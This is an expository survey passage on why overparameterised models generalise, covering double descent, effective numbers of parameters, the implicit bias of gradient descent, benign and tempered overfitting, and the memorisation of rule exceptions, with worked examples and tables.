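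Suppose a nearest-neighbour method has 100 training examples and predicts the average label of the 5 closest to the new input. Five weights equal 1/5 and the rest are zero, so the squared weights add up to 5 × 1/25 = 0.2, and the effective number of parameters is 100 × 0.2 = 20. This number would be 100 if the method copied the label of the single nearest example, and 1 if it always predicted the average of all 100 labels. In general, with $n$ training examples and $k$ neighbours it is $n/k$, so averaging fewer labels gives more effective parameters.

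For ordinary linear regression with fewer parameters than examples, the measure equals the raw parameter count when calculated on the training inputs. The important step was to calculate it on new inputs as well, because a model can treat the two very differently. The numbers below show how much the two values can differ for the linear model used in the earlier tables, with 100 examples and uncorrelated inputs. They follow from the formulas of Hastie and colleagues.

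| Raw parameters | Effective parameters, training inputs | Effective parameters, new inputs | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 90 | 90 | 900 | 9 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.45 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 4.61 |

On the training inputs, the effective number of parameters rises to 100 and stays there, because a model that fits exactly predicts each training example's own label. On new inputs, the effective number rises sharply near the threshold and then falls. Measured on new inputs, the model with 1,000 raw parameters is about as simple as the one with 10.

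When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters for new inputs in the tree, boosting and regression experiments, the double descent curves became U-shaped, because points from the second descent moved left, towards lower complexity. They also point out that statisticians traditionally measured error at the training inputs with freshly drawn labels. On that measure, a model that fits the training data exactly cannot improve by getting larger, which is why statisticians did not encounter double descent earlier.

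If the labels have noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and the weights $s_i(x)$ do not depend on the labels, the noise in a prediction has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i s_i(x)^2$. The effective number of parameters is therefore the average noise variance of the predictions, multiplied by $n/\sigma^2$. In the linear model, this is the error from fitted noise, rescaled. A plot of error against this number has one component of the error on its horizontal axis, so the error peak naturally ends up at the right-hand end. Allerbo and Schön make this objection, saying that the measure is implicitly close to being defined by generalisation error.

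The table also shows that the effective number of parameters does not determine how well a model predicts. The models with 50 and 200 raw parameters both have 100 effective parameters, but their errors are 1 and 3.5, because the larger model misses half of the signal.

It is still useful because, unlike test error, it can be calculated for new inputs without their labels. Curth and colleagues used it to choose among boosted models that all had zero training error, and they chose a good one, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

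Allerbo and Schön propose a measure that uses no labels or errors. For each input, they take the gradient of the model's output with respect to its parameters, and they compare these gradients across inputs. Complexity is 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between them. If all the gradients point the same way, any weight change that alters one prediction alters the others too, and the complexity is 0. If they are at right angles, the model can adjust each prediction separately, and the complexity is 1. This measures how complicated a function the model could produce, while Curth's measure concerns the function it did produce. The two can differ because a complex model can always produce a simple function, for instance by setting its weights to zero. Much of the disagreement over double descent comes from using the word "complexity" for both.

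### The same count for a neural network

Curth and colleagues did not settle the question for deep networks, because a network's prediction is not obviously a weighted sum of training labels. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) found a way to write it approximately as one. They follow the prediction for a single input $x$ through training and add up the small changes made at each step.

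With squared error, one step of gradient descent on a batch $B$ changes the weights in proportion to the gaps between labels and current predictions. If the step is small, the prediction changes by about

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \frac{\lambda}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \big(\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x_i)\big)\,\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate and the gradients are taken with respect to the weights just before the step. Before training, the predictions do not depend on the labels. After one step each prediction is its starting value plus a weighted sum of labels and starting predictions. Substituting each step into the next keeps that form, so the final prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels plus a term that comes from the starting weights. The effective number of parameters then follows from the same formula as before.

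Approximating each training step separately is much more accurate than treating the whole of training as one linear step. On the task of distinguishing handwritten threes from fives, it reduced the approximation error by orders of magnitude, and the remaining error was negligible at small learning rates.

Jeffares and colleagues then trained networks with one hidden layer, at many widths, to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Test error followed a double descent curve. The effective number of parameters on the training images rose with width throughout, but on the test images it rose up to the threshold and then fell. Past the threshold, wider networks therefore averaged less over the training labels when fitting the training images and more when predicting new ones. The same divergence between training and test inputs appeared in cases of grokking, where test error improves long after training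 error has reached zero.

This is the best evidence that the account of Curth and colleagues extends to neural networks, but the derivation requires squared error and the approximation requires small learning rates. The method also needs the gradient for every training and test example at every step, which is probably too much computation for very large networks. The gradients change as a network learns features, so the weights $s_i$ depend on the labels, and the link between effective parameters and noise variance is no longer exact.

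### Flexible models that prefer simple solutions

Wilson agrees that parameter count is the wrong measure of complexity and explains double descent with what he calls soft inductive biases. The classical way to prevent overfitting is to use a model that cannot represent complicated functions. A soft bias leaves the model able to represent them but favours simpler functions that fit the data equally well.

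His running example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of $x$:

$$\text{loss} = \text{data misfit} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the penalty on a coefficient of a given size is 512 times as large for $x^{10}$ as for $x$. If the data lie on a straight line, the model fits a straight line, despite its many other coefficients. If the data are more complicated, it uses higher powers as needed, despite their larger penalties. Wilson compared a penalised 15th-order polynomial with a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, on three target functions and many dataset sizes. The penalised model did at least as well as both in every case, matching the 2nd-order model on small datasets and the unpenalised 15th-order model on large ones.

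Neural networks have no such penalty in their loss, but Wilson argues that increasing their size itself favors simpler solutions. Up to the threshold, a larger network fits more of the data, and the data determine more of its weights. Past the threshold, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, so they can't be distinguished by training loss. As the network grows further, flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, make up a growing share of the possible settings and become easier to find. Flat solutions tend to be simpler, and test error falls.

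To follow this process, he uses the effective dimensionality of the loss around a solution:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how sharply the loss curves along direction $i$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed positive constant. A direction counts as nearly 1 if its curvature is much larger than $\alpha$ and nearly 0 if it is much smaller, so the sum is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. In ResNet18s of increasing width on CIFAR-100, the sum rose until the interpolation regime and then fell along with the test loss.

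Researchers disagree about whether the measure also works for linear regression. Wilson reports that it falls past the threshold in a linear model with many weakly informative features. Curth and colleagues say that this kind of measure does not decrease past the threshold in linear regression, and so cannot explain the peak. They seem to be right, at least when the inputs are uncorrelated, because the data still determine $n$ directions however many parameters there are, and the curvature along those directions grows as parameters are added.

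Wilson's more general argument rests on bounds that depend on the solution found and not on how many functions the model can represent. One of them applies to any list of possible models with a probability $P(h)$ assigned to each model $h$ before seeing the data. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, and with errors between 0 and 1,

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

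If the prior gives simpler models more probability, a trained network that compresses to $C$ bits has $\ln(1/P(h))$ of at most about $C \ln 2 + 2 \ln C$. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the generalization gap is at most 24 percentage points for a network that compresses to 8,000 bits and 12 for one that compresses to 2,000. The number of weights affects the bound only through the compressed size. A network with 1.5 million parameters would take 48 million bits if stored at 32 bits per weight, and the bound would be useless. With compression, the bound can be useful even for large networks, and Wilson cites one of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of parameters.

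These bounds show that a heavily overparameterised network can have a generalisation guarantee, which is a reason not to be alarmed by its size. They don't explain why training finds compressible solutions. Wilson treats it as an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased toward simple solutions, and suggests as a partial answer that the volume of flat solutions grows with network size.

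### Whether the peak matters in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, question how much effort the peak deserves. They class double descent as an edge case, a surprising result that rarely appears in applications. Early stopping and other regularisation, which are ordinary practice, usually remove the peak. They also point out that the peak generally does not appear in large studies of how language models and image Transformers improve with size.

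They worry that researchers will produce explanations that fit the curve but have no further use. To illustrate this, they counted how many weights in a network become prime numbers after rounding, and showed that the count follows test error through both double descent and grokking, a real but useless correlation. They advise using such phenomena to test broad theories, and they credit double descent with prompting researchers to re-examine the bias–variance trade-off, memorisation and harmless overfitting. Their point also applies to complexity measures. A measure that rises and falls with test error is explanatory only if it also predicts cases it wasn't designed for.

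A defender of double descent can accept most of this. The hypothesis about effective complexity predicts the missing peak in studies of large language models, because models far below the interpolation threshold should improve with size, and Wilson notes that large language models are in many cases not overparameterised. Small datasets are different because an ordinary network can fit all of the data.

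Regularisation and early stopping do not always remove the double descent peak. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a short summary of the 2019 experiments, describes the peak as appearing when networks are trained without either. But the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues includes a run with weight decay and noisy labels that still had a peak. ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 with the original labels also had a peak as model size increased, even when the researchers stopped each network at its best epoch.

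The defender's main reply to Curth and colleagues is that a new axis does not change any network's test error. Someone who trains networks of several widths to completion on noisy labels will find that a middle width does worse than both a narrower and a wider one, whatever the effective number of parameters is. That person also has to choose the width, which determines how much memory and computing the network needs, while the effective number is available only after training. Because the experimenter changes only the width, the peak can't come from switching by hand from one kind of growth to another, as it did with trees.

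The shape of the test error curve over raw network size also depends on the training settings. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) reports networks with one hidden layer, trained on a subset of MNIST, whose test error fell a second time between about 50 and 1,000 hidden units and then rose again. Networks with 4,000 to 8,000 units reached zero training error but had very large test errors, although the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues would suggest steady improvement in this regime. Longer training helped the widest networks only very slowly. Setting the learning rate to 0.01 and training for 4,000 epochs brought their test error back down and restored the usual double descent curve.

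## How gradient descent chooses among solutions that fit the data

Two networks of the same width can fit the same training data perfectly and still have very different test errors. When a model has more parameters than it needs, many settings of its weights fit the data equally well. The starting weights and the update rule determine which one a training run reaches. For linear regression, a short proof shows which solution this is. For networks with hidden units, there are theorems about restricted cases and experiments on small problems.

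### The shortest solution in least squares

Take $n$ training examples with inputs $x_i$ and targets $y_i$, and a model that predicts $w \cdot x$. With half the mean squared error as the loss and a learning rate $\lambda$, one step of gradient descent is

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

The bracket is a single number for each example, so every step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to $w$. If $w$ starts at zero, it is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, including at the point $w^*$ where training ends. If some choice of weights fits the data exactly and the learning rate is small enough, $w^*$ also fits the data exactly.

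Now let $w'$ be any other weights that fit. Both make the same prediction on every training input, so the difference $d = w' - w^*$ satisfies $d \cdot x_i = 0$ for all $i$. Since $w^*$ is a weighted sum of the $x_i$, it follows that $d \cdot w^* = 0$, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|w'\|^2 = \|w^*\|^2 + \|d\|^2 > \|w^*\|^2$$

So gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution.

For example, suppose there is one training input, $(2, 1)$, with target 5. Any weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$ fit it. If the weights start at $(0,0)$ and the learning rate is 0.1, the prediction error halves at each step, and the weights move through $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.75)$ towards $(2,1)$. If they start at $(0,5)$, the prediction is already 5, so the gradient is zero and the weights never move.

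| Method | Start | End | Squared length | Prediction for a new input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | (0, 1) | (1.6, 1.8) | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Gradient descent | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | 25 | 5 |
| Adam | (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 5.6 | 1.67 |

All four solutions fit the training example, but their predictions for the new input differ. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that, in general, gradient descent on a least-squares loss ends at the solution nearest to the starting weights among those that fit the data.

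The proof also covers minibatches, because the gradient of a minibatch is a weighted sum of training inputs too. It doesn't cover Adam, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's past gradients. In the example, the gradient of the first weight is always twice that of the second, but the division cancels this difference, so both weights move equally.

The training example doesn't determine whether $(2,1)$ or $(0,5)$ is closer to the true weights. The minimum-norm solution predicts well only if the true weights have a suitable structure, for instance if the signal lies along the directions in which the inputs vary most.

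### The small-norm hypothesis for networks

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro suggested in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) that something similar happens in networks. They shrank the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 100 pixels and trained networks with one hidden layer on them, without weight decay or any other explicit penalty. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as they added more.

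Larger networks might have lower test error because they can represent the true function better. To rule this out, the researchers took 2,000 training examples and replaced all the labels, including those in the test set, with the predictions of a tiny network, which had 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. Any network at least that large could then represent the target exactly. Test error still fell as width increased beyond the point where training error reached zero, even when 5% of the labels were made random. Training on the whole dataset at every step gave almost the same results, so the randomness of minibatches was not the cause.

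Neyshabur and colleagues proposed that training leads to solutions with small weights, and that wider networks can fit the data with smaller weights. They also worked out what small weights would imply for networks of ReLUs, which are hidden units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. If a unit's incoming weights have length $a$ and its outgoing weight is $b$, multiplying $a$ by a positive number and dividing $b$ by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. The smallest value of $\frac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$ reachable this way is $a|b|$. So a penalty on all squared weights is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of the absolute outgoing weights, with each unit's incoming weights limited to length 1. Under this penalty, once there are more hidden units than training examples, extra units do not change the best achievable value.

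That theorem concerns an explicit penalty. The claim that training without a penalty has the same effect was a hypothesis, and later proofs cover only parts of it.

### Margins in homogeneous networks

With cross-entropy loss, the weights keep growing after the network has fitted the data, so they have no final size to compare. Soudry and colleagues showed that the weights of a linear classifier still converge in direction to the maximum-margin separator. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended part of this result to deep networks.

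A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its weights by $c > 0$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. A ReLU network with $L$ layers has this property if its units have no bias terms, which are constants added to a unit's input. For two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, the normalised margin is

$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i \, y_i f(x_i)}{\|\theta\|^L}$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Doubling the weights of a three-layer network multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 8, so $\bar\gamma$ depends only on the direction of the weights.

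Lyu and Li assume a loss that decays exponentially as margins grow, such as cross-entropy, and a network that at some point reaches a training loss low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the difference between it and $\bar\gamma$ shrinks to zero. The direction of the weights approaches a KKT point of the problem

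$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

A KKT point satisfies conditions that every optimum of this problem must satisfy, much as every minimum of a smooth function has zero slope. These conditions guarantee the optimum for a linear classifier but not for a deep network, where Vardi notes that a KKT point may not even be a local optimum. So the theorem shows that training tends towards small weights for a given margin, but not that it finds the smallest.

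For ReLU networks, the proof covers only gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. With ordinary steps, the proof requires a smooth network. Networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, are not homogeneous, and Vardi describes their implicit bias as poorly understood. He also says it is unclear whether known margin-based guarantees are tight enough to explain test error at realistic dataset sizes.

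Convergence is also very slow. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a constant learning rate, its normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs and still growing. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. Ordinary training runs are therefore unlikely to come close to the limit the theorem describes.

### The scale of the starting weights

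Lyu and Li's result applies in the limit of endless training with cross-entropy, whatever the starting weights are. With squared error or a finite training time, the scale of the starting weights can determine the solution.

The one-example problem shows how. Replace each weight with $w_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2$, which gives a small two-layer network that can represent the same linear functions. Start all of the $u_j$ and $v_j$ at the same value $a$, so that $w$ starts at $(0,0)$ for every $a$. Solving the equations of gradient flow gives

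$$w_j = 2a^2 \sinh(c\,x_j)$$

where $c$ is the same for both inputs and grows until the example fits. With the input $(2,1)$ and target 5, the solutions are:

| Starting value $a$ | Final $w_1$ | Final $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.04 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 2.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 0.02 |
| Close to zero | 2.50 | 0.00 |

All these networks compute the same function before training and fit the same example afterwards. With a large initialization, the $u_j$ and $v_j$ change by only a small fraction of their size, so the network behaves like a linear model and ends at the minimum-norm solution. Researchers call this the kernel regime. With a small initialization, the weight on the larger input grows much faster, and training ends at the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which ignores the second input.

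Vardi reports a similar result for classifiers built from diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights. With large starting weights, training that stops at a fixed small loss leads to the solution that is best by squared length, while training indefinitely leads to a sparser one. Small starting weights help if only a few inputs matter, and may hurt if many do. In the two-layer networks of Montanari and Urbani, output weights that start too large prevent feature learning.

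### Finite steps and small batches

Real training takes steps of finite size, and this has an effect of its own. Let $C$ be the training loss and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. Over a time $\lambda$, gradient flow bends as the slope changes, while a gradient descent step goes straight. To make gradient flow reach the same point as the step, one can replace $C$ with

$$C + \frac{\lambda}{4}\|\nabla C\|^2$$

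The gradient of the added term is $\frac{\lambda}{2}H\nabla C$. Over the time $\lambda$, it moves the weights by $-\frac{\lambda^2}{2}H\nabla C$, which cancels the bend in the path, apart from terms of order $\lambda^3$. Gradient descent with finite steps therefore approximates gradient flow with a penalty on large gradients.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the version for minibatches. If an epoch consists of $m$ minibatches with losses $C_1, \dots, C_m$, the modified loss is

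$$C + \frac{\lambda}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|\nabla C_k\|^2$$

The average of the squared minibatch gradients equals the squared full gradient plus the variance of the minibatch gradients. The penalty is stronger with a larger learning rate, and also with smaller batches, because the variance is roughly proportional to one over the batch size. The result describes the average path over random orders of the minibatches during one epoch, and holds when the learning rate is small but finite. Smith and colleagues also found that adding the penalty explicitly could improve test accuracy at small learning rates.

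With squared error, the gradient of each example is zero once the model fits it exactly, so this penalty is zero at every solution that fits all the data and cannot rank them by itself. It can only change which one training reaches. In linear regression started from zero weights, it doesn't change that either, because the proof that training reaches the minimum-norm solution holds for minibatches of any size.

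Rigorous results like these mostly concern shallow or linear networks, and full-batch gradient descent or gradient flow. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure the effect in larger networks. They compare the actual weight updates, or the final weights, with what the loss gradient alone would produce, and fit a candidate penalty to the difference. The method recovered penalties they had added to the training. They also used it to estimate how much dropout, which switches off random units during training, acts like a penalty on squared weights. The method can only find penalties of a form chosen in advance, so they recommend retraining the network with the estimated penalty to check that the result is similar.

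### Full-batch training

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet18 on the full CIFAR-10 training set at every step and matched the test accuracy of minibatch training. This suggests that minibatch noise is not essential to the good predictions of large networks, which many researchers have credited to stochastic gradient descent. Minibatch training reached about 95.7% test accuracy, while full-batch training with the same settings reached only about 75%. Taking more steps and limiting the size of the gradient raised full-batch accuracy to about 94%. An explicit penalty on gradient size, together with further tuning, closed the remaining gap.

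So minibatch noise can be replaced. But the added penalty is close to the one that Smith and colleagues derived for minibatch training, and the full-batch runs still used gradient descent. The experiment therefore does not show how well a network would predict if a different procedure had found its weights.

### Networks found by random sampling

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) fit networks without gradient descent. They repeatedly drew all of a network's weights at random and kept the networks that classified every training example correctly. Their volume hypothesis is that among all weight settings that fit the data, those that predict well on new data take up far more of the space than those that predict badly. If so, almost any method of finding a fit would tend to find one that predicts well, mainly because of the architecture. They found that sampled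 and trained networks had similar test accuracy when compared at similar values of a rescaled training loss.

The method works only for tiny problems, because random guessing matches 16 two-class labels on average once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 labels once in about 4.3 billion.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the similarity to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny as soon as every example is on the right side of the boundary. The gradients then almost vanish, and training stops with some examples very close to the boundary. Peleg and Hein also used Kaiming initialisation, the usual practice, which scales the random weights to the size of each layer. The table gives the average test accuracy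 of 2,000 networks for each method, all of them LeNets (small convolutional networks) trained on 16 images to tell zeros from sevens.

| How the weights were found | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 82.8% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, weights start between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, Kaiming initialisation | 96.3% |

The starting scale doesn't affect the sampled networks, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks doesn't change their answers.

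In another test, Peleg and Hein began gradient descent from sampled networks that already classified every training example correctly. Test accuracy improved in almost all cases. In the least-squares example, weights that started at $(0,5)$ never moved, but with cross-entropy loss the weights keep changing even after the network classifies every training example correctly.

They then varied the width and depth of a fully connected network, a small ResNet and LeNet, using up to 32 MNIST images or 24 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. For each setting, they averaged over 100 networks that fit the training images and repeated the experiment with four different training sets.

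| Change | Test accuracy, random sampling | Test accuracy, gradient descent | Chance that a random network fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More width | About the same | Improves | About the same |
| More depth | Falls | Falls or stays the same | Falls |

Width helped only when gradient descent found the weights, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit to the optimiser. They attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, because it appeared in both trained and sampled networks. Chiang and colleagues had concluded that width also improves sampled networks, but they grouped networks by a loss rescaled by the size of the weights, which is not comparable between widths. Peleg and Hein got the opposite trend when they rescaled the loss based on how sharply the output responds to the input. Average test accuracy does not depend on which rescaling is used.

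When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 images, it fitted them all and had high test accuracy. Its weights therefore have settings that predict well, but gradient descent did not find them from only a few images.

The architecture also accounts for much of the accuracy in these experiments. Sampled networks got 83% right with 16 training images, compared with 50% for guessing. The results come from two-class problems with very little data. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth hurts in general, since deeper networks often do better with enough data.

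Later theory supports the finding on width but not the one on depth. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of weight matrices, as a simple stand-in for neural networks. They proved that randomly sampled solutions predict worse as width grows and better as depth grows. Whether depth helps sampled networks therefore seems to depend on the problem.

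Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers with several batch sizes and found lower test error with smaller batches. The gap in test error between small and large batches was 1.61 percentage points, and the loss around the large-batch solution curved about 12 times as sharply in its steepest direction. This correlation does not show that the flatter solution caused the lower error. One objection to such comparisons is that rescaling a network's weights can change the measured sharpness without changing any of its predictions.

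### When fitting noise is harmless

Even if gradient descent ends at the minimum-norm solution, that solution fits all the noise in the training labels. Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Benign overfitting in linear regression*, worked out when this does no harm. Let $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ be the true variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions. After setting aside the $k$ strongest directions, they measure the rest with two effective ranks:

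$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k} s_i}{s_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k} s_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k} s_i^2}$$

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both equal the number of remaining directions. If one direction dominates, both are close to 1. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times the number of examples $n$. Then, up to constant factors, the error from fitted noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is

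$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

as long as this is smaller than $\sigma^2$. Overfitting is benign if $k^*/n$, $n/R_{k^*}$ and $r_0/n$ all go to zero as $n$ grows. The first two conditions make the noise harmless, and the condition on $r_0$ ensures that the model still learns the signal. In words, the inputs need a few strong directions that carry the signal and a very large number of weak ones that can absorb the noise. The weak directions must have little variance in total compared with $n$ times the strongest variance.

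For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and the inputs have 10 directions with variance 1 and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. The weak parts of any two inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, so the model can fit the noise using a separate combination of weak weights for each example. The weak part of a new input is nearly at right angles to all these combinations, so they hardly affect its prediction. Since $k^* = 10$, the formula gives a noise error of about $0.01\sigma^2 + 0.01\sigma^2$, where the first term is the error of a regression on the ten strong directions alone. The model also loses little of the signal. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 10, which has the same effect as a ridge penalty and shrinks the strong weights by about 1%.

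The benefit depends on the weak directions being both numerous and low in variance. If their variance were 1 instead of 0.0001, the strong weights would shrink by about 99% and the model would lose the signal. With only 1,500 weak directions, the noise error would be of the same order as $\sigma^2$.

These conditions are restrictive when the input distribution stays fixed as $n$ grows. Bartlett and colleagues showed that variances proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$ fall too fast for benign overfitting, which requires them to fall only slightly faster than $1/i$, for instance like $1/(i \ln^2 i)$. Benign overfitting occurs more easily when the number of input dimensions grows faster than the number of examples.

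### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argued that most models that fit noisy data exactly fall between harmless and disastrous. They classify overfitting by what happens to a method's test error as the number of training examples grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best possible value, tempered if it approaches a worse but finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit or, in classification, approaches chance.

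A simple tempered method is to copy the label of the nearest training example. Suppose 10% of all labels in a two-class problem are wrong and the classes are otherwise perfectly separable. With unlimited data, the copied label and the new example's label are each wrong 10% of the time, so they disagree in $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$ of cases. The best possible error is 10%.

Mallinar and colleagues used an established approximation to calculate the class for kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. A kernel is the function that measures the similarity. It implies a list of features, and the rate at which their variances fall determines the class when there is no penalty:

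| How feature variances fall | Class | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Barely faster than $1/i$, such as $1/(i \ln^2 i)$ | Benign | Specially built kernels |
| Like $1/i^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$ | Tempered | Laplace kernel, kernels that describe very wide ReLU networks |
| Faster than any power of $i$ | Catastrophic | Gaussian kernel |

In the tempered case, the squared error on new data, including its noise, approaches $\alpha\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the unavoidable error from noise. For the Laplace kernel, $\alpha = 1 + 1/d$ when the inputs fill $d$ dimensions, so fitting the noise raises the error to twice $\sigma^2$ in one dimension but only 10% above $\sigma^2$ in ten.

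They then trained deep networks on data with noisy labels. Networks that fitted every label behaved in a tempered way, with test error moderately above the best possible, by an amount that depended on the noise. Networks they stopped early appeared benign. The definitions concern unlimited data, so these results from finite datasets suggest which class the networks belong to but don't prove it. On a small dataset, the class also matters less than the size of the error at that dataset size.

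### Learning a rule and storing exceptions

Fitting labels that follow no pattern is sometimes useful. A language model should learn how English forms the past tense and also remember that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, *Physical Review X*, 2026) analyses a model of this situation. Each input is a list of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers. A fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the $n$ training labels follow a linear rule, which gives $+1$ on one side of a plane and $-1$ on the other. The remaining labels, called facts, are random. The ratio $n/d$ stays fixed as both grow.

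During training, the facts are indistinguishable from label noise. The evaluation differs because it measures both the model's error on new inputs that follow the rule and the share of facts it gets wrong when given them again.

A linear model cannot do well on both. Kernel regression can, because its features have a linear part of strength $\mu_1$, which learns the rule, and a nonlinear part of strength $\mu_\star$, which can store the facts. In high dimensions the nonlinear part also acts like a built-in penalty of size $\mu_\star^2$, the self-induced regularisation that Mei and Montanari described. For squared error, Farné and colleagues found that the error on the rule is lowest when the built-in and explicit penalties add up to

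$$\mu_1^2 \cdot \frac{\pi - 2(1-\varepsilon)^2}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}$$

If the built-in penalty alone exceeds this total, the best explicit penalty is zero. The fraction is the label variance that a linear function cannot explain, divided by the variance that it can. The table shows the results of applying the formula with 10% facts to the kernels of three very wide networks whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. The networks differ in the function that each hidden unit computes.

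| Hidden unit | Total penalty needed | Built-in penalty $\mu_\star^2$ | Explicit penalty still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth step (erf) | 0.399 | 0.040 | 0.358 |
| ReLU | 0.235 | 0.091 | 0.144 |
| Hard step (sign) | 0.598 | 0.363 | 0.235 |

With no explicit penalty, all three kernels recall every fact. The explicit penalty that gives the best predictions of the rule also makes them fail to recall some facts. A kernel whose built-in penalty exactly equals the total needed can recall every fact and give its best predictions of the rule. If the built-in penalty is larger, the kernel still recalls every fact but predicts the rule less accurately.

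When 10% of the examples are facts and there are two rule examples per input dimension, the best kernel regression has an error of 20.8% on the rule, close to the best possible 20.1%. The relative gap widens with more data, since quadrupling the dataset eventually halves the error of kernel regression but cuts the best possible error to a quarter.

Farné and colleagues also tested networks that learn their features. They used 6,144 CIFAR-10 images, in which cats and dogs had correct labels and 1,228 cars had random ones. After training a convolutional network, they froze everything except its output layer and refitted that layer with penalties of many sizes. With random, untrained features, the penalty that gave the best accuracy on new cats and dogs left the network unable to reproduce many of the car labels. With features learned by a four-layer network, the most accurate version still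 reproduced every car label. They do not claim that depth alone caused the difference.

It is an open question whether a network with trained features can match the best possible rate on the original problem while recalling every fact. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* addresses a related version of this question for a minimal transformer. In that construction, one part of the network's internal representation carries the best possible prediction of the rule, and a statistically independent part leaves room to store the facts.

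## Early stopping and weight decay

Practitioners limit overfitting mainly by stopping gradient descent early or by penalising large weights. In linear regression the two methods have almost the same effect. Both shrink the fitted weights most in the directions where the training inputs vary least, which are also the directions where noise causes the most error.

### Early stopping as a penalty

By training time $t$, gradient descent from zero weights has covered a fraction $1 - e^{-Lt}$ of the distance to the best-fitting weight $\hat w$, where $L$ is the sample variance along the direction. Weight decay adds a second force, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step. With decay of strength $a$, one direction follows

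$$\frac{dw}{dt} = L(\hat w - w) - a\,w$$

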